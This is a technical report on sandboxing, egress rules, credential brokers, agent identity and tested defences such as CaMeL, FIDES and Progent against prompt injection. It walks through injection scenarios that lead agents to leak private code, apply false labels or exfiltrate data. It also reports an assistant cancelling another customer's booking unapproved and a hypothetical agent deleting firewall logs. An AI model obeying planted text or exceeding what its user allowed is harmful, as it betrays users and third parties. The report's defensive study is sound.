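Some network rules list IP addresses instead of domain names, and many cloud systems support them by default. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes a design for agents on Kubernetes, which runs containers across many computers. He explains that address rules don't suit these agents because the addresses of a model provider's service can change while its name stays the same. A fixed list will block the service when it moves to a new address, and may let the agent reach whoever uses the old address next.

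A name-based rule stores the hostname, and the network software tracks its current IP addresses. Support varies among the three largest cloud providers, according to Podala Narasimha. Microsoft offers it as a paid add-on and warns that performance may drop above about 1,000 requests a second per pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. Google allows at most 50 addresses per name. Amazon's standard network rules for Kubernetes don't support names, so customers need extra software or a proxy that all traffic must pass through.

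Google also offers a managed sandbox for agents on Kubernetes. It isolates code with gVisor, blocks network connections by default, and keeps sandboxes ready so a new one is available in under a second.

In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can reach only a name-lookup service, the model provider and a gateway to its tools. The sample rule permits lookups of any name, so it leaves open the route that Tracekit Box closes. The model provider also receives whatever private data the agent has read. Egress rules can't prevent this because the agent needs to reach its model, but the design can reduce how much private data the agent reads.

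### Helpers and tool servers

An allowlist that permits only a package registry can still give an agent indirect access to other sites, because some registries and caches fetch files from them. Ghosh warns that the standard download service for the Go programming language retrieves packages from whatever host a package's name specifies. An agent could therefore use it to pass private data to an unlisted server, and Ghosh says the only remedy is a shorter list. Lampson's transitivity rule was meant to prevent this situation.

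Even a helper meant to reach only approved sites adds to the software that has to be secure, as the flaws in OpenAI's package proxy showed. Security also depends on the helper's operators, who can add a function or change who may upload files without consulting the firms that allow the helper.

After an outside researcher showed that Cowork could send files to a stranger's account on an approved host, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as "a capability grant". Approving a host permits every function it offers, including those the developer has never used.

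By this standard, a convenient allowlist can grant a lot of access. The cloud version of Codex has an optional preset for common software packages that allows about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. As with the web allowlists that Weichselbaum and colleagues studied, a longer list is more likely to include a host that offers an unsafe function.

A cache can also reduce the number of outside parties that the agent contacts. By default, Codex's web search uses pages that OpenAI has already collected instead of fetching them live from each site. The user then relies on OpenAI's cache, but the pages can still contain planted instructions.

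A tool server is a program that gives an agent functions such as searching a database or posting to a chat, often through the Model Context Protocol. If it runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox's rules don't apply to its connections. In Claude Code, tool servers on the user's computer have the user's full access, and the built-in web-fetching tool isn't restricted by the sandbox's list of allowed domains. Similarly, the firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent covers commands the agent starts but not tool servers or setup steps.

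Suppose a firm's sandbox blocks every website except the code host, but the agent also has a tool server that can send email. When the agent sends a message through the tool server, the connection to the mail service bypasses the sandbox's proxy. The tool server therefore needs its own rules for which messages to allow.

The location of a tool server also determines whose network rules apply. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes some tool servers that connect from the developer's environment and others that connect from OpenAI's service. The developer's egress rules can restrict only the first kind, because traffic from the second never passes through the developer's network.

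Moving every tool inside the sandbox isn't always practical. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine updated, and sometimes needed programs on the user's computer. It now treats them like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which to allow. When Claude Code works unattended, Anthropic recommends running the entire program in a container, a virtual machine or a broader operating-system sandbox, so that local tool servers run inside it too.

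Podala Narasimha proposes giving each tool server its own network rules and sending every tool call through a gateway. The gateway checks both the tool's name and what the call would do, since the same tool might restart a service or shut it down. It also stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and blocks the tool if the description changes after approval. This check covers only part of the risk, because a remote tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same.

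### Network access for one task

Most allowlists apply for as long as an agent runs. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) suggest starting an agent with no network access and giving it a capability for each task. Each capability would specify a destination, the type of data the agent may send there and the purpose. A trusted authority would issue it in a form the agent could not forge, and a program running alongside the agent would check it before letting any message out.

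The idea comes from network designs of the early 2000s that protected receivers from unwanted traffic by making senders get permission before using much of a receiver's bandwidth. With an agent, the person who needs protection is usually the one whose data is leaving, and the receiver may be the attacker. Tran and colleagues therefore have the organisation issue the permission.

The rules are based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on its sender, recipient, subject, content and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, an agent may share a user's medical details with a health service, but not with a restaurant when booking a table. A destination rule that approves both can't make this distinction.

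Some products already have a limited version of per-task access. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent lists the hosts that a command needs, and a separate model reviews the list together with the command. If the model approves, only that command can reach the hosts, and only while it runs. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets also limit an agent to the sites relevant to its task. Both restrict destinations much more closely than a permanent allowlist, but neither restricts the type of data the agent may send.

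Tran and colleagues do not specify how detailed the permissions should be. For the triage agent, permission to "send data to the code host" would be no better than an ordinary allowlist. Permission to "comment on this report, without private code, to help the engineers" would prohibit the leak into the public repository, but the firm would need a new permission for every report and some way to recognise private code. A short extract might be easy to detect, but a description of how the code works would be harder.

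If everything the agent writes were labelled according to what it has read, almost every comment would be marked private, as in ADEPT. Tran and colleagues instead propose using fixed rules for clear cases and sending difficult ones to a separate model that considers the context. They acknowledge that an attacker may be able to mislead this model by manipulating its context, and that the system cannot control data once it leaves the organisation.

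The proposal identifies what destination rules leave out, but it is a design with no test results. Its clearest benefit would come from the parts fixed rules can check, such as a permission's destination and duration. Judging data and purpose would still depend on labels or another model, and both can be wrong.

### What containment costs

Isolating an agent from the rest of a computer can also prevent a company's security software from monitoring the agent. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which checks each computer for suspicious files and programs. This software can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which it detects only as a single opaque process. Administrators can retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

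In its own deployment of Codex, OpenAI combines endpoint software's alerts about unusual activity with Codex's logs, which record the user's request, the agent's actions and any blocked connections. Another AI agent compares the two and sends its analysis to the security team. Codex's logs may help explain why an action happened, but they can contain source code and private prompts, so OpenAI has to protect them.

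Sandboxes can also be incompatible with the operating system or with programs the agent runs. On recent versions of Ubuntu Linux, the default security policy prevents Claude Code's sandbox from starting until an administrator adds an exception. The container program Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, and GitHub's command-line tool may fail inside it on macOS. Anthropic suggests running both programs outside the sandbox. The GitHub tool then runs without the sandbox's protection, with the user's full access and its own stored credentials.

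Someone also has to keep the lists of permitted hosts up to date. OpenAI says that finding the right domains can take "trial and error". When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request where people review the agent's proposed change. The warning shows the blocked address and the command that made the request. This helps the developer fix a broken installation, but it also makes it easy to approve the address without asking why the agent needed it.

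Allowlists tend to grow because a missing host causes an immediate problem and an unnecessary one usually doesn't. In Claude Code, a user who selects "Yes, and don't ask again" adds the host for future sessions. An organisation can prevent this by locking the list, but then an administrator has to add each missing host. A locked list is probably manageable for an agent with a narrow, repetitive job, such as bug triage, but it is much harder to maintain for a general assistant whose tasks change every day.

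### Builders' descriptions and outside tests

Almost all these accounts come from people who built the systems or proposed the designs. They are the best evidence of which threats the builders considered and what they meant each boundary to do, but they are weaker evidence that a boundary works, and companies have reason to emphasise the parts that do. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it wrote that even a successful prompt injection was "fully isolated". Its current documentation says the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary", which fits much better with its use of a proxy that doesn't read encrypted traffic.

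Some builders also report their mistakes, and those reports deserve more weight. Anthropic says the established hypervisors, system call filters and container software in its products held up, while flaws appeared in the parts it built itself, including its egress proxy. Similarly, Ghosh's Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but automated tests with malformed input found nine bugs, six of them in the egress proxy. One bug could have sent a real credential to the wrong host while the signed record listed the right one. Ghosh fixed all nine, but has not yet tested whether a capable agent told to escape the sandbox could find another.

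Outside tests are less common. Pirch and colleagues examined four agent systems, including NemoClaw, which NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview* describes as a package for running existing agents inside OpenShell. They found that several protections failed in practice, even against attackers with modest abilities, and that operating the systems securely required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates for the Kubernetes design and instead lists the experiments needed to test it.

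## How credentials are kept from agents or narrowed

Egress rules determine which services an agent can reach, and its credentials determine what it can do there. A firm can reduce the risk from the triage agent's token by keeping it out of the sandbox or by replacing it with one that has fewer permissions.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes three ways for an intermediary to give a program limited access to a service. The intermediary can pass on the program's requests itself, ask the service to issue a narrower credential, or make a narrower credential from the one it holds. The paper is about cloud services, but the same options exist for agents.

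### The credential broker

A credential broker passes on the agent's requests. It is a trusted component outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to approved requests, so the agent never holds it. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a version in which customers write small programs, called outbound Workers, to act as brokers. If the triage agent ran on this system, it would read a bug report in five steps:

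1. The agent sends the code host an ordinary request for the report, without a token.
2. Cloudflare's software intercepts the request and passes it to the outbound Worker, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox.
3. The Worker checks which host the request is for and which sandbox sent it. It can also check the type of request, for example to allow reading but not writing.
4. If the request passes, the Worker looks up the token for that sandbox, adds it and sends the request to the code host.
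5. The code host accepts the token and replies, and the agent receives the report.

Cloudflare's platform supplies the sandbox's identifier, so the agent doesn't have to prove its identity. This helps because any secret the agent used as proof would be another credential to steal.

The broker has to decrypt a request before it can add a token, so Cloudflare gives each sandbox its own certificate authority and keeps the private key in a process outside the sandbox. Customers can also change the rules while the agent works. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the sandbox downloads a project and its packages, and then a new rule blocks all further web requests.

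Cloudflare compares this design with simpler ones. Putting an API key in the sandbox is easiest, but the customer then has to trust that nothing inside will leak it. A workload identity token is safer because it only identifies the program, which exchanges it for an access token that soon expires. But many services don't accept identity tokens, so the platform has to build the exchange itself. Cloudflare lists eight properties of an ideal system and concludes that its product has all of them, but gives no measurements.

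Anthropic recommends the same pattern in its guide for developers and describes two ways to build it. A proxy can decrypt the agent's traffic and add credentials, which works with any web service. Or the developer can give the agent a custom tool, such as one for git, and have a service outside the sandbox make the authenticated request. This avoids decrypting traffic and can also limit the agent to the operations the developer includes.

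### What a broker prevents

A broker prevents an outsider who controls the agent from stealing the credential and using it after the sandbox shuts down. Planted text can't make the agent reveal a token it doesn't have, and a malicious library can't find the token in the sandbox's files or memory. A stolen token might work from any computer until it expires or someone cancels it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, attributes many substantial security incidents to the loss and misuse of long-lived tokens.

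A broker does not stop the agent from misusing the service while its access lasts. If planted text leads the agent to apply a false label, the broker still adds the token to that request. Cloudflare's simplest example adds the secret to every request to the chosen host, regardless of what the request does.

Stricter broker rules can reduce the harm, especially when a service offers only broad permissions. The firm's broker could block comments outside the private repository even if the token allows them. A broker can also reject credentials that the agent got from someone else. After the disclosure that Cowork could send files to a stranger's account, Anthropic added a proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the session's own token.

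The agent may also obtain credentials that the broker doesn't control. NIST warns that an agent could find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more permissions. It also points to elicitation, a Model Context Protocol feature that lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. The protocol's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, because a user who replies with a password gives the agent a credential directly.

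A broker also stores many secrets in one place. Anthropic considers this a benefit because one store is easier to protect than copies spread across many agents. But it can also make a fault in the broker more serious. A bug in Tracekit Box, for example, could have sent a real credential to the wrong host.

### Adding limits to a token

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson and colleagues designed it as an alternative to ordinary cloud tokens, which give any holder unconditional access.

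Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short string, called a signature here. Anyone with the key can recompute the signature. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the key, or recover the key from a signature.

Suppose the code host has a secret root key, K, and issues the firm a token with the identifier "triage-71". The token contains the identifier and a first signature, HMAC(K, "triage-71"), and gives full access to the firm's repositories. To restrict the token, the firm adds a line of text called a caveat and signs it using the previous signature as the key. The new signature replaces the old one.

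| Caveat added | Signature | Access that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | s₀ = HMAC(K, "triage-71") | Reading and writing in all the firm's repositories |
| "repository = product" | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "repository = product") | Reading and writing in one repository |
| "operation = read" | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read") | Reading one repository |
| "time < 14:10" | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 14:10") | Reading one repository until 14:10 |

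If the firm does this at 14:00, the agent gets a token that works for ten minutes. The token contains the identifier, the three caveats and s₃, but none of the earlier signatures. When the agent uses it, the code host finds K from the identifier, recomputes the signatures in order and compares the last one with s₃. If they match, the code host checks that the request meets every caveat.

The agent can add another caveat, because the only key it needs is s₃. It can't remove the time limit, because a token without it would need the signature s₂, which the agent can't compute from s₃. If it deleted or edited the time limit but kept s₃, the code host would compute a different final signature and reject the token. Adding a later deadline wouldn't help either, because the request must meet all the caveats, including the earlier deadline.

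These guarantees apply only if the agent never had a broader version of the token, because anyone who kept a copy with s₀ would still have full access. The firm therefore has to keep the original token outside the sandbox and add the caveats there.

The triage agent can't post comments with a read-only token. The firm could use the original token to derive a second one that permits only labels and comments on the current report. With these two tokens, the agent couldn't copy private code into the public repository, but it could still apply a false label.

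Some caveats require confirmation from a third party. For example, the firm could require its own review service to approve each comment. The macaroon would then contain two encrypted copies of a new key, one for the review service and one for the code host. If the review service approved the comment, it would issue a second macaroon signed with the new key, and the agent would send both macaroons to the code host. The code host needs no relationship with the review service. The review service would still have to judge whether a comment was harmful. The same method can require proof that nobody has revoked the token.

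Birgisson and colleagues write that caveats can limit the purpose for which a service authorises a request. This is true only if the purpose can be stated as a condition that the service or a third party can check. For example, a caveat can limit a request to reading one repository, but it can't limit a request to "only help the engineers", because neither the service nor a third party can check that.

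Verifying a macaroon requires its root key, and anyone with that key can rewrite the caveats, so only the service that issued the macaroon can verify it. Birgisson and colleagues (2014) concede that macaroons' only real advantages over older public-key designs are efficiency and ease of adoption. In slides from 2024, Madden still listed the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

### What OAuth tokens can express

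Unlike macaroons, OAuth is standardised. An OAuth token usually lists its permissions as scopes, short names defined by the service, such as "write comments". A program can't edit the scopes, so it has to ask an authorisation server for a narrower token. A scope normally covers a whole category of actions and doesn't specify which report the agent may comment on or why. NIST calls the scopes in traditional tokens static and coarse-grained, and points to several extensions that address this or related weaknesses.

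With token exchange (RFC 8693), a program gives the authorisation server one token and receives another, which may have fewer permissions or be for a different service. The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for them. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a white paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends token exchange for requests from one organisation's systems to another's. The token can then show who authorised the agent, but not why the agent chose a particular action.

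Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) replace short scope names with a structured description of the requested permission. For example, a program could request permission to add one comment to report 4127, or to pay a stated amount to a named shop. Of the standards here, this one comes closest to expressing a purpose, because a sufficiently detailed permission has few uses beyond the intended one. A service could also include a field for the reason, show it to the person approving the request, and keep a record of it, but the service couldn't verify that a later comment served that purpose.

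DPoP (RFC 9449) binds a token to a private key. The program uses the key to sign a short proof for each request, and the service rejects the token without a valid proof, so a thief who gets only the token can't use it. The proof covers the request's type and address but not its content, and a misled agent can still produce a valid proof for a request that posts a harmful comment. DPoP also offers little protection if the private key is as easy to steal as the token.

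These extensions are useful only if services implement them. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, said that agents and their users expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. Until more services check detailed permissions, a firm may have to enforce them in its own broker.

### Reaching a resource and acting on it

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had removed another customer from a waiting list while using a gym's booking system. The assistant's user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

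CoSAI (2026) uses this case to distinguish being able to reach a resource from being allowed to act on it. The assistant had legitimate access to the booking system, so a better sandbox would not have stopped it. Its access was limited to certain functions of the system but not to its own user's bookings. CoSAI recommends tying each action to the person or agent responsible, the operation, the resource and any conditions. The assistant could then have cancelled only its own user's bookings.

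But according to the assistant's own log, the booking system didn't check whether a person was entitled to cancel a reservation. A narrower token would probably have made no difference, because that same system would have had to check the new limit. Either the gym had to fix its system or the assistant's operator had to enforce the limit in a broker.

CoSAI's distinction also doesn't cover the triage agent's false label, where the firm may have approved the agent, the operation and the report.

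### Whose identity an agent uses

Many people let agents log in with the user's credentials. This is convenient because the agent immediately has the same access as the user, and it can't exceed the user's permissions. NIST objects that shared credentials make it impossible to tell who did what, which is especially serious for payments and health records. It wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it.

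CoSAI distinguishes the permissions an agent has in its own right from those it uses on someone's behalf. For the latter, it recommends tokens that name both the agent and the person. The choice affects how well an organisation can trace and limit an agent's actions:

| | Agent uses the user's login | Agent uses only its own permissions | Agent acts for a named user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The log shows the user, even for actions they didn't choose | The log shows the agent but may not show who asked | The log shows both |
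| Revocation | Cancelling the login also locks out the user | The operator can cut off the agent, which affects everyone who uses it | The operator can end the agent's access for one user |
| Excess permission | The agent can do everything the user can | The agent may have permissions that the person asking lacks | The agent's permissions should never exceed the user's |

An agent with its own permissions can become a confused deputy. In an invented example from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), an organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so it can install software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. If it had been limited to the employee's permissions, the deletion would presumably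 have failed.

Under CoSAI's rules, a delegated permission must not exceed what the person delegating it is allowed to do, and it should shrink each time one agent passes work to another. Organisations should also limit how many times agents can pass a permission on. When someone revokes a permission, every permission derived from it should end too.

The triage agent doesn't fit this model well, because the customers who send reports have no permissions in the repository to delegate. An engineer could delegate some of theirs, but the agent works on reports as they arrive, without an engineer asking. The simplest choice is therefore to give the agent its own identity with very few permissions. The log would then record which agent applied a false label, but not that a customer's text prompted it. In another of the Directorate's examples, an attacker uses a purchasing agent's permissions to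 change contracts and approve payments. The actions appear under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and nobody notices for some time.

CoSAI also recommends tying the identity of higher-risk agents to a signed record of their code and model. Software can then block an agent if someone has replaced its model. This wouldn't catch prompt injection, which leaves the code and model unchanged. CoSAI suggests considering the agent's current task and recent behaviour as well, but someone then has to decide what behaviour is normal.

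It is also unclear how long an agent's identity should last. CoSAI's summary proposes short-lived identities, but a later section recommends one that lasts for the agent's whole life. The two recommendations may be compatible if each run gets a temporary identity derived from a permanent one. Booth and colleagues say NIST wants to know whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or change with each task.

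Anthropic has a partial solution in Cowork, which gives its virtual machine a per-session token that can be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials. The problem is harder for outside companies, which NIST says may struggle to distinguish a consumer's agent from the consumer, especially if they share a login. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is in the early stages of developing agent credentials that would be bound to the user.

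### The guidance so far

NIST is still preparing its main project on agent identity. The draft by Booth and colleagues was open for comment until April 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. This abstract for a talk in November still called the demonstration project "planned". NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre responsible for the project, says it has released a summary of the comments and will review further feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI.)

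The centre plans to produce a practice guide with examples built in its laboratories from commercial products. The first phase covers agents that organisations run themselves and leaves agents from untrusted sources, such as those that strangers use to place orders with a shop, for a later phase.

In the meantime, NIST has published shorter pieces, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) in October. In September, it also finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The guidelines cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

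In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the triage agent, at least while it can read the firm's private code.

The agencies also recommend keeping a register of approved agents, refusing access to any agent that isn't on it, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions. They say delegated permissions should expire, and organisations should check permissions each time an agent acts, not only when it starts. In their example, an attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to a customer-support agent, which can still reach sensitive account functions because it relies on approvals from start-up. Saltzer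 and Schroeder warned about this kind of reliance on earlier approvals in 1975.

A specification can establish what a token permits and what a correct implementation must refuse. The evidence for macaroons is unusually strong here because Birgisson and colleagues cite complete security proofs for three versions of the design. Those proofs address whether someone can forge a macaroon or remove its caveats, but not whether the firm chose sensible caveats.

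NIST, CoSAI and the six agencies largely agree, and all recommend giving agents separate identities and narrow permissions. Their agreement is some evidence for this advice, but they draw on the same security tradition, and NIST based its August post partly on industry comments. The guidance reflects what experienced people expect to go wrong, and the agencies' scenarios are illustrations, not case studies.

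None of these documents reports whether organisations that followed the advice had fewer incidents, or how much useful work their agents could no longer do. Cutting a token's lifetime from one hour to ten minutes gives a thief less time to use it, but a firm can't learn from the specifications how much harm that would prevent, or whether stricter rules in its broker would prevent more for the same effort.

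## Experiments on agents under attack

Researchers can measure how much harm a restriction prevents by giving an agent ordinary work, planting instructions in the material it reads, and comparing the results with and without the restriction. Many use a test that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024).

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

AgentDojo simulates a bank, a travel agency, the chat service Slack, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and files. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Separate injection tasks specify an attacker's goal, such as a payment to the attacker's account. AgentDojo puts the attacker's instructions in text that the agent will read and an outsider could plausibly have written, such as an email or a web page.

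The test pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. In the first version, the workspace had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, or 240 cases, and the four settings together had 629. After each case, a short program inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because planted text that misled the agent might also mislead the judge.

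AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Each score can mislead without the others. An agent that refuses every request resists every attack but completes no tasks. A weak model can also look safe because it fails at the attacker's task as often as at the user's. This is probably why Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. The models they tested in 2024 completed less than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases. Adding a separate detector for planted instructions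 reduced that rate to 8%.

### CaMeL

A detector has to recognise an attack to stop it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and others described in 2025, instead limits what planted text can influence. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague, Julie. According to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

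1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, summarises them and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and the people who may read them.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
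4. The interpreter stores the summary and tags it according to the data it came from.
5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

If the notes contain an instruction to email them to an outsider, it might cause the quarantined model to write a bad summary. But the plan has no step that emails an outsider, and the notes can't add one. The policy covers the data that goes into the planned steps, so it could block sending the summary if Julie isn't allowed to read the notes. An ordinary agent, which keeps everything in a single list of messages, lacks the separation that CaMeL provides.

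### FIDES and a label check

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read every source may read it.

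FIDES checks these labels before a tool call. One rule permits an important action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Another lets the agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A developer can require both rules for a tool, or accept a call that satisfies either.

With labels alone, reading one untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore hides such data in variables. The planning model sees a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool or a quarantined model without reading the email's text. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it can also open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the email's labels.

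In the bug-triage example, suppose a planted sentence leads the agent to write a comment containing private code and post it in the public repository. The labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's instructions | Trusted | Everyone |
| The customer's report | Untrusted | Engineers and the customer |
| The private code | Trusted | Engineers |
| A comment based on all three | Untrusted | Engineers |

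Only the engineers are on all three lists, so only they may read the comment. Anyone can read the public repository, so the rule on recipients blocks the call. The same comment could go in the private repository, where only engineers would see it. A hostname check can't distinguish between the two repositories. The label check also doesn't need to recognise the code, because a description of how the code works gets the same label as an exact copy.

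Trust labels on data are less useful for preventing a serious fault from being falsely marked "duplicate", because a rule that required trusted data would block every triage label, including the correct ones. Costa and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the quarantined model must answer yes or no or pick from a fixed list, and the policy treats these answers as safe to act on. This would sharply limit the influence of planted text, but the text could still cause a false triage label.

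### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without tracking where data came from. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example that the agent may send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. Some tasks need more permissions later. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, it may learn only from the email that it needs to use Slack. The model can then propose new rules, and a program called a solver compares them with the old ones. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

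A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. Any other change needs approval from a person or from a standing rule. Planted text might persuade the model to propose a dangerous permission, but the solver would still identify it as an expansion. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

For the triage agent, such rules would work like a narrower token: they could stop the public leak but not the false label.

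### Attacks stopped and work lost

All three defences greatly reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo or a version of it:

| Defence | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed, on a separate test |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | 152 cases | 0 cases | Completion fell from 84% to 50% |
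| Progent with GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |

The rows come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The CaMeL figures are from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran CaMeL without any data policies. The FIDES completion rates are averages over the four settings. Progent's figures are from the latest version of its paper and assume a careless user who approves every expansion.

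The FIDES results also show what hiding data contributes. The label rules also stopped every attack when Costa and colleagues applied them to an ordinary agent that read everything directly, but that agent completed only 42% of its tasks. Without the rules, FIDES allowed 21 attacks, because its planner could open untrusted variables and then act freely. A better planning model reduced the loss of useful work. With OpenAI's o1 and no rules, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent.

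CaMeL also seems to reduce some models' performance on ordinary tasks more than others'. In the Peters-Gill tests, the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 percentage points, compared with 21.6 across all five models. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output to get reasonable results.

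*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger loss. Its researchers tested their own system and adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on the same 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29 ordinary tasks, while Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59. The researchers had a rival system to promote and had to adapt CaMeL to their test, so CaMeL may be able to complete more than 29.

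These defences also use more text tokens (the units model providers charge for, not access tokens). CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model. FIDES also needs extra calls to a quarantined model, and Costa and colleagues had not optimised it for efficiency. Progent uses extra model calls to write its rules and decide whether to update them.

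Defenses can add far more tokens for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a version of CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, while a version of FIDES added 29.6 times. The FIDES version resent the full history to the planner at every step, whereas the CaMeL version called the planner once.

Results on other tests are mixed. Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark, where most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. But *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear benefit from Progent or a simplified version of CaMeL for agents that work through a command shell. This conclusion applies only to the paper's own adaptations, and its version of CaMeL lacked the interpreter and the quarantined model. A shell may also be harder to restrict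 because one tool can do almost anything. *Flowsh* (2026) proposes building information-flow control into the shell itself.

### Designs from 2026

Prudentia, Microsoft's successor to FIDES, is designed to reduce how often an agent needs human approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based defences. Benchmarks score an undefended agent as if someone had approved everything, although real products often ask for approval before important actions. The researchers therefore counted the tasks that each agent could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every important action finished 24.3% of tasks alone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia.

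Prudentia does better because its planner has access to the labels and rules, so it can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse an item, which marks the item as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. The risk is that a user who endorses an email also endorses any planted sentence they missed. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person asked would stop every attack.

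Passing work between agents creates another problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Planted text from the database ended up in the summary, which one agent included in its instructions to another. The second agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so it also sent the data to an outsider. Every attack that got past CaMeL in their larger test worked this way. Their successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and no attack succeeded against it in 949 cases on each of five models. *CaMeLoT* instead extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a way of stating rules about the order of events, to check a plan before it runs.

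The order of events also matters for confidentiality. Most authorisation software checks each request separately, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on what the agent read earlier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes keeping a record of each session. Once an agent has read confidential data, the system can withdraw the agent's permission to send anything outside, including messages that would have been allowed at the start of the session.

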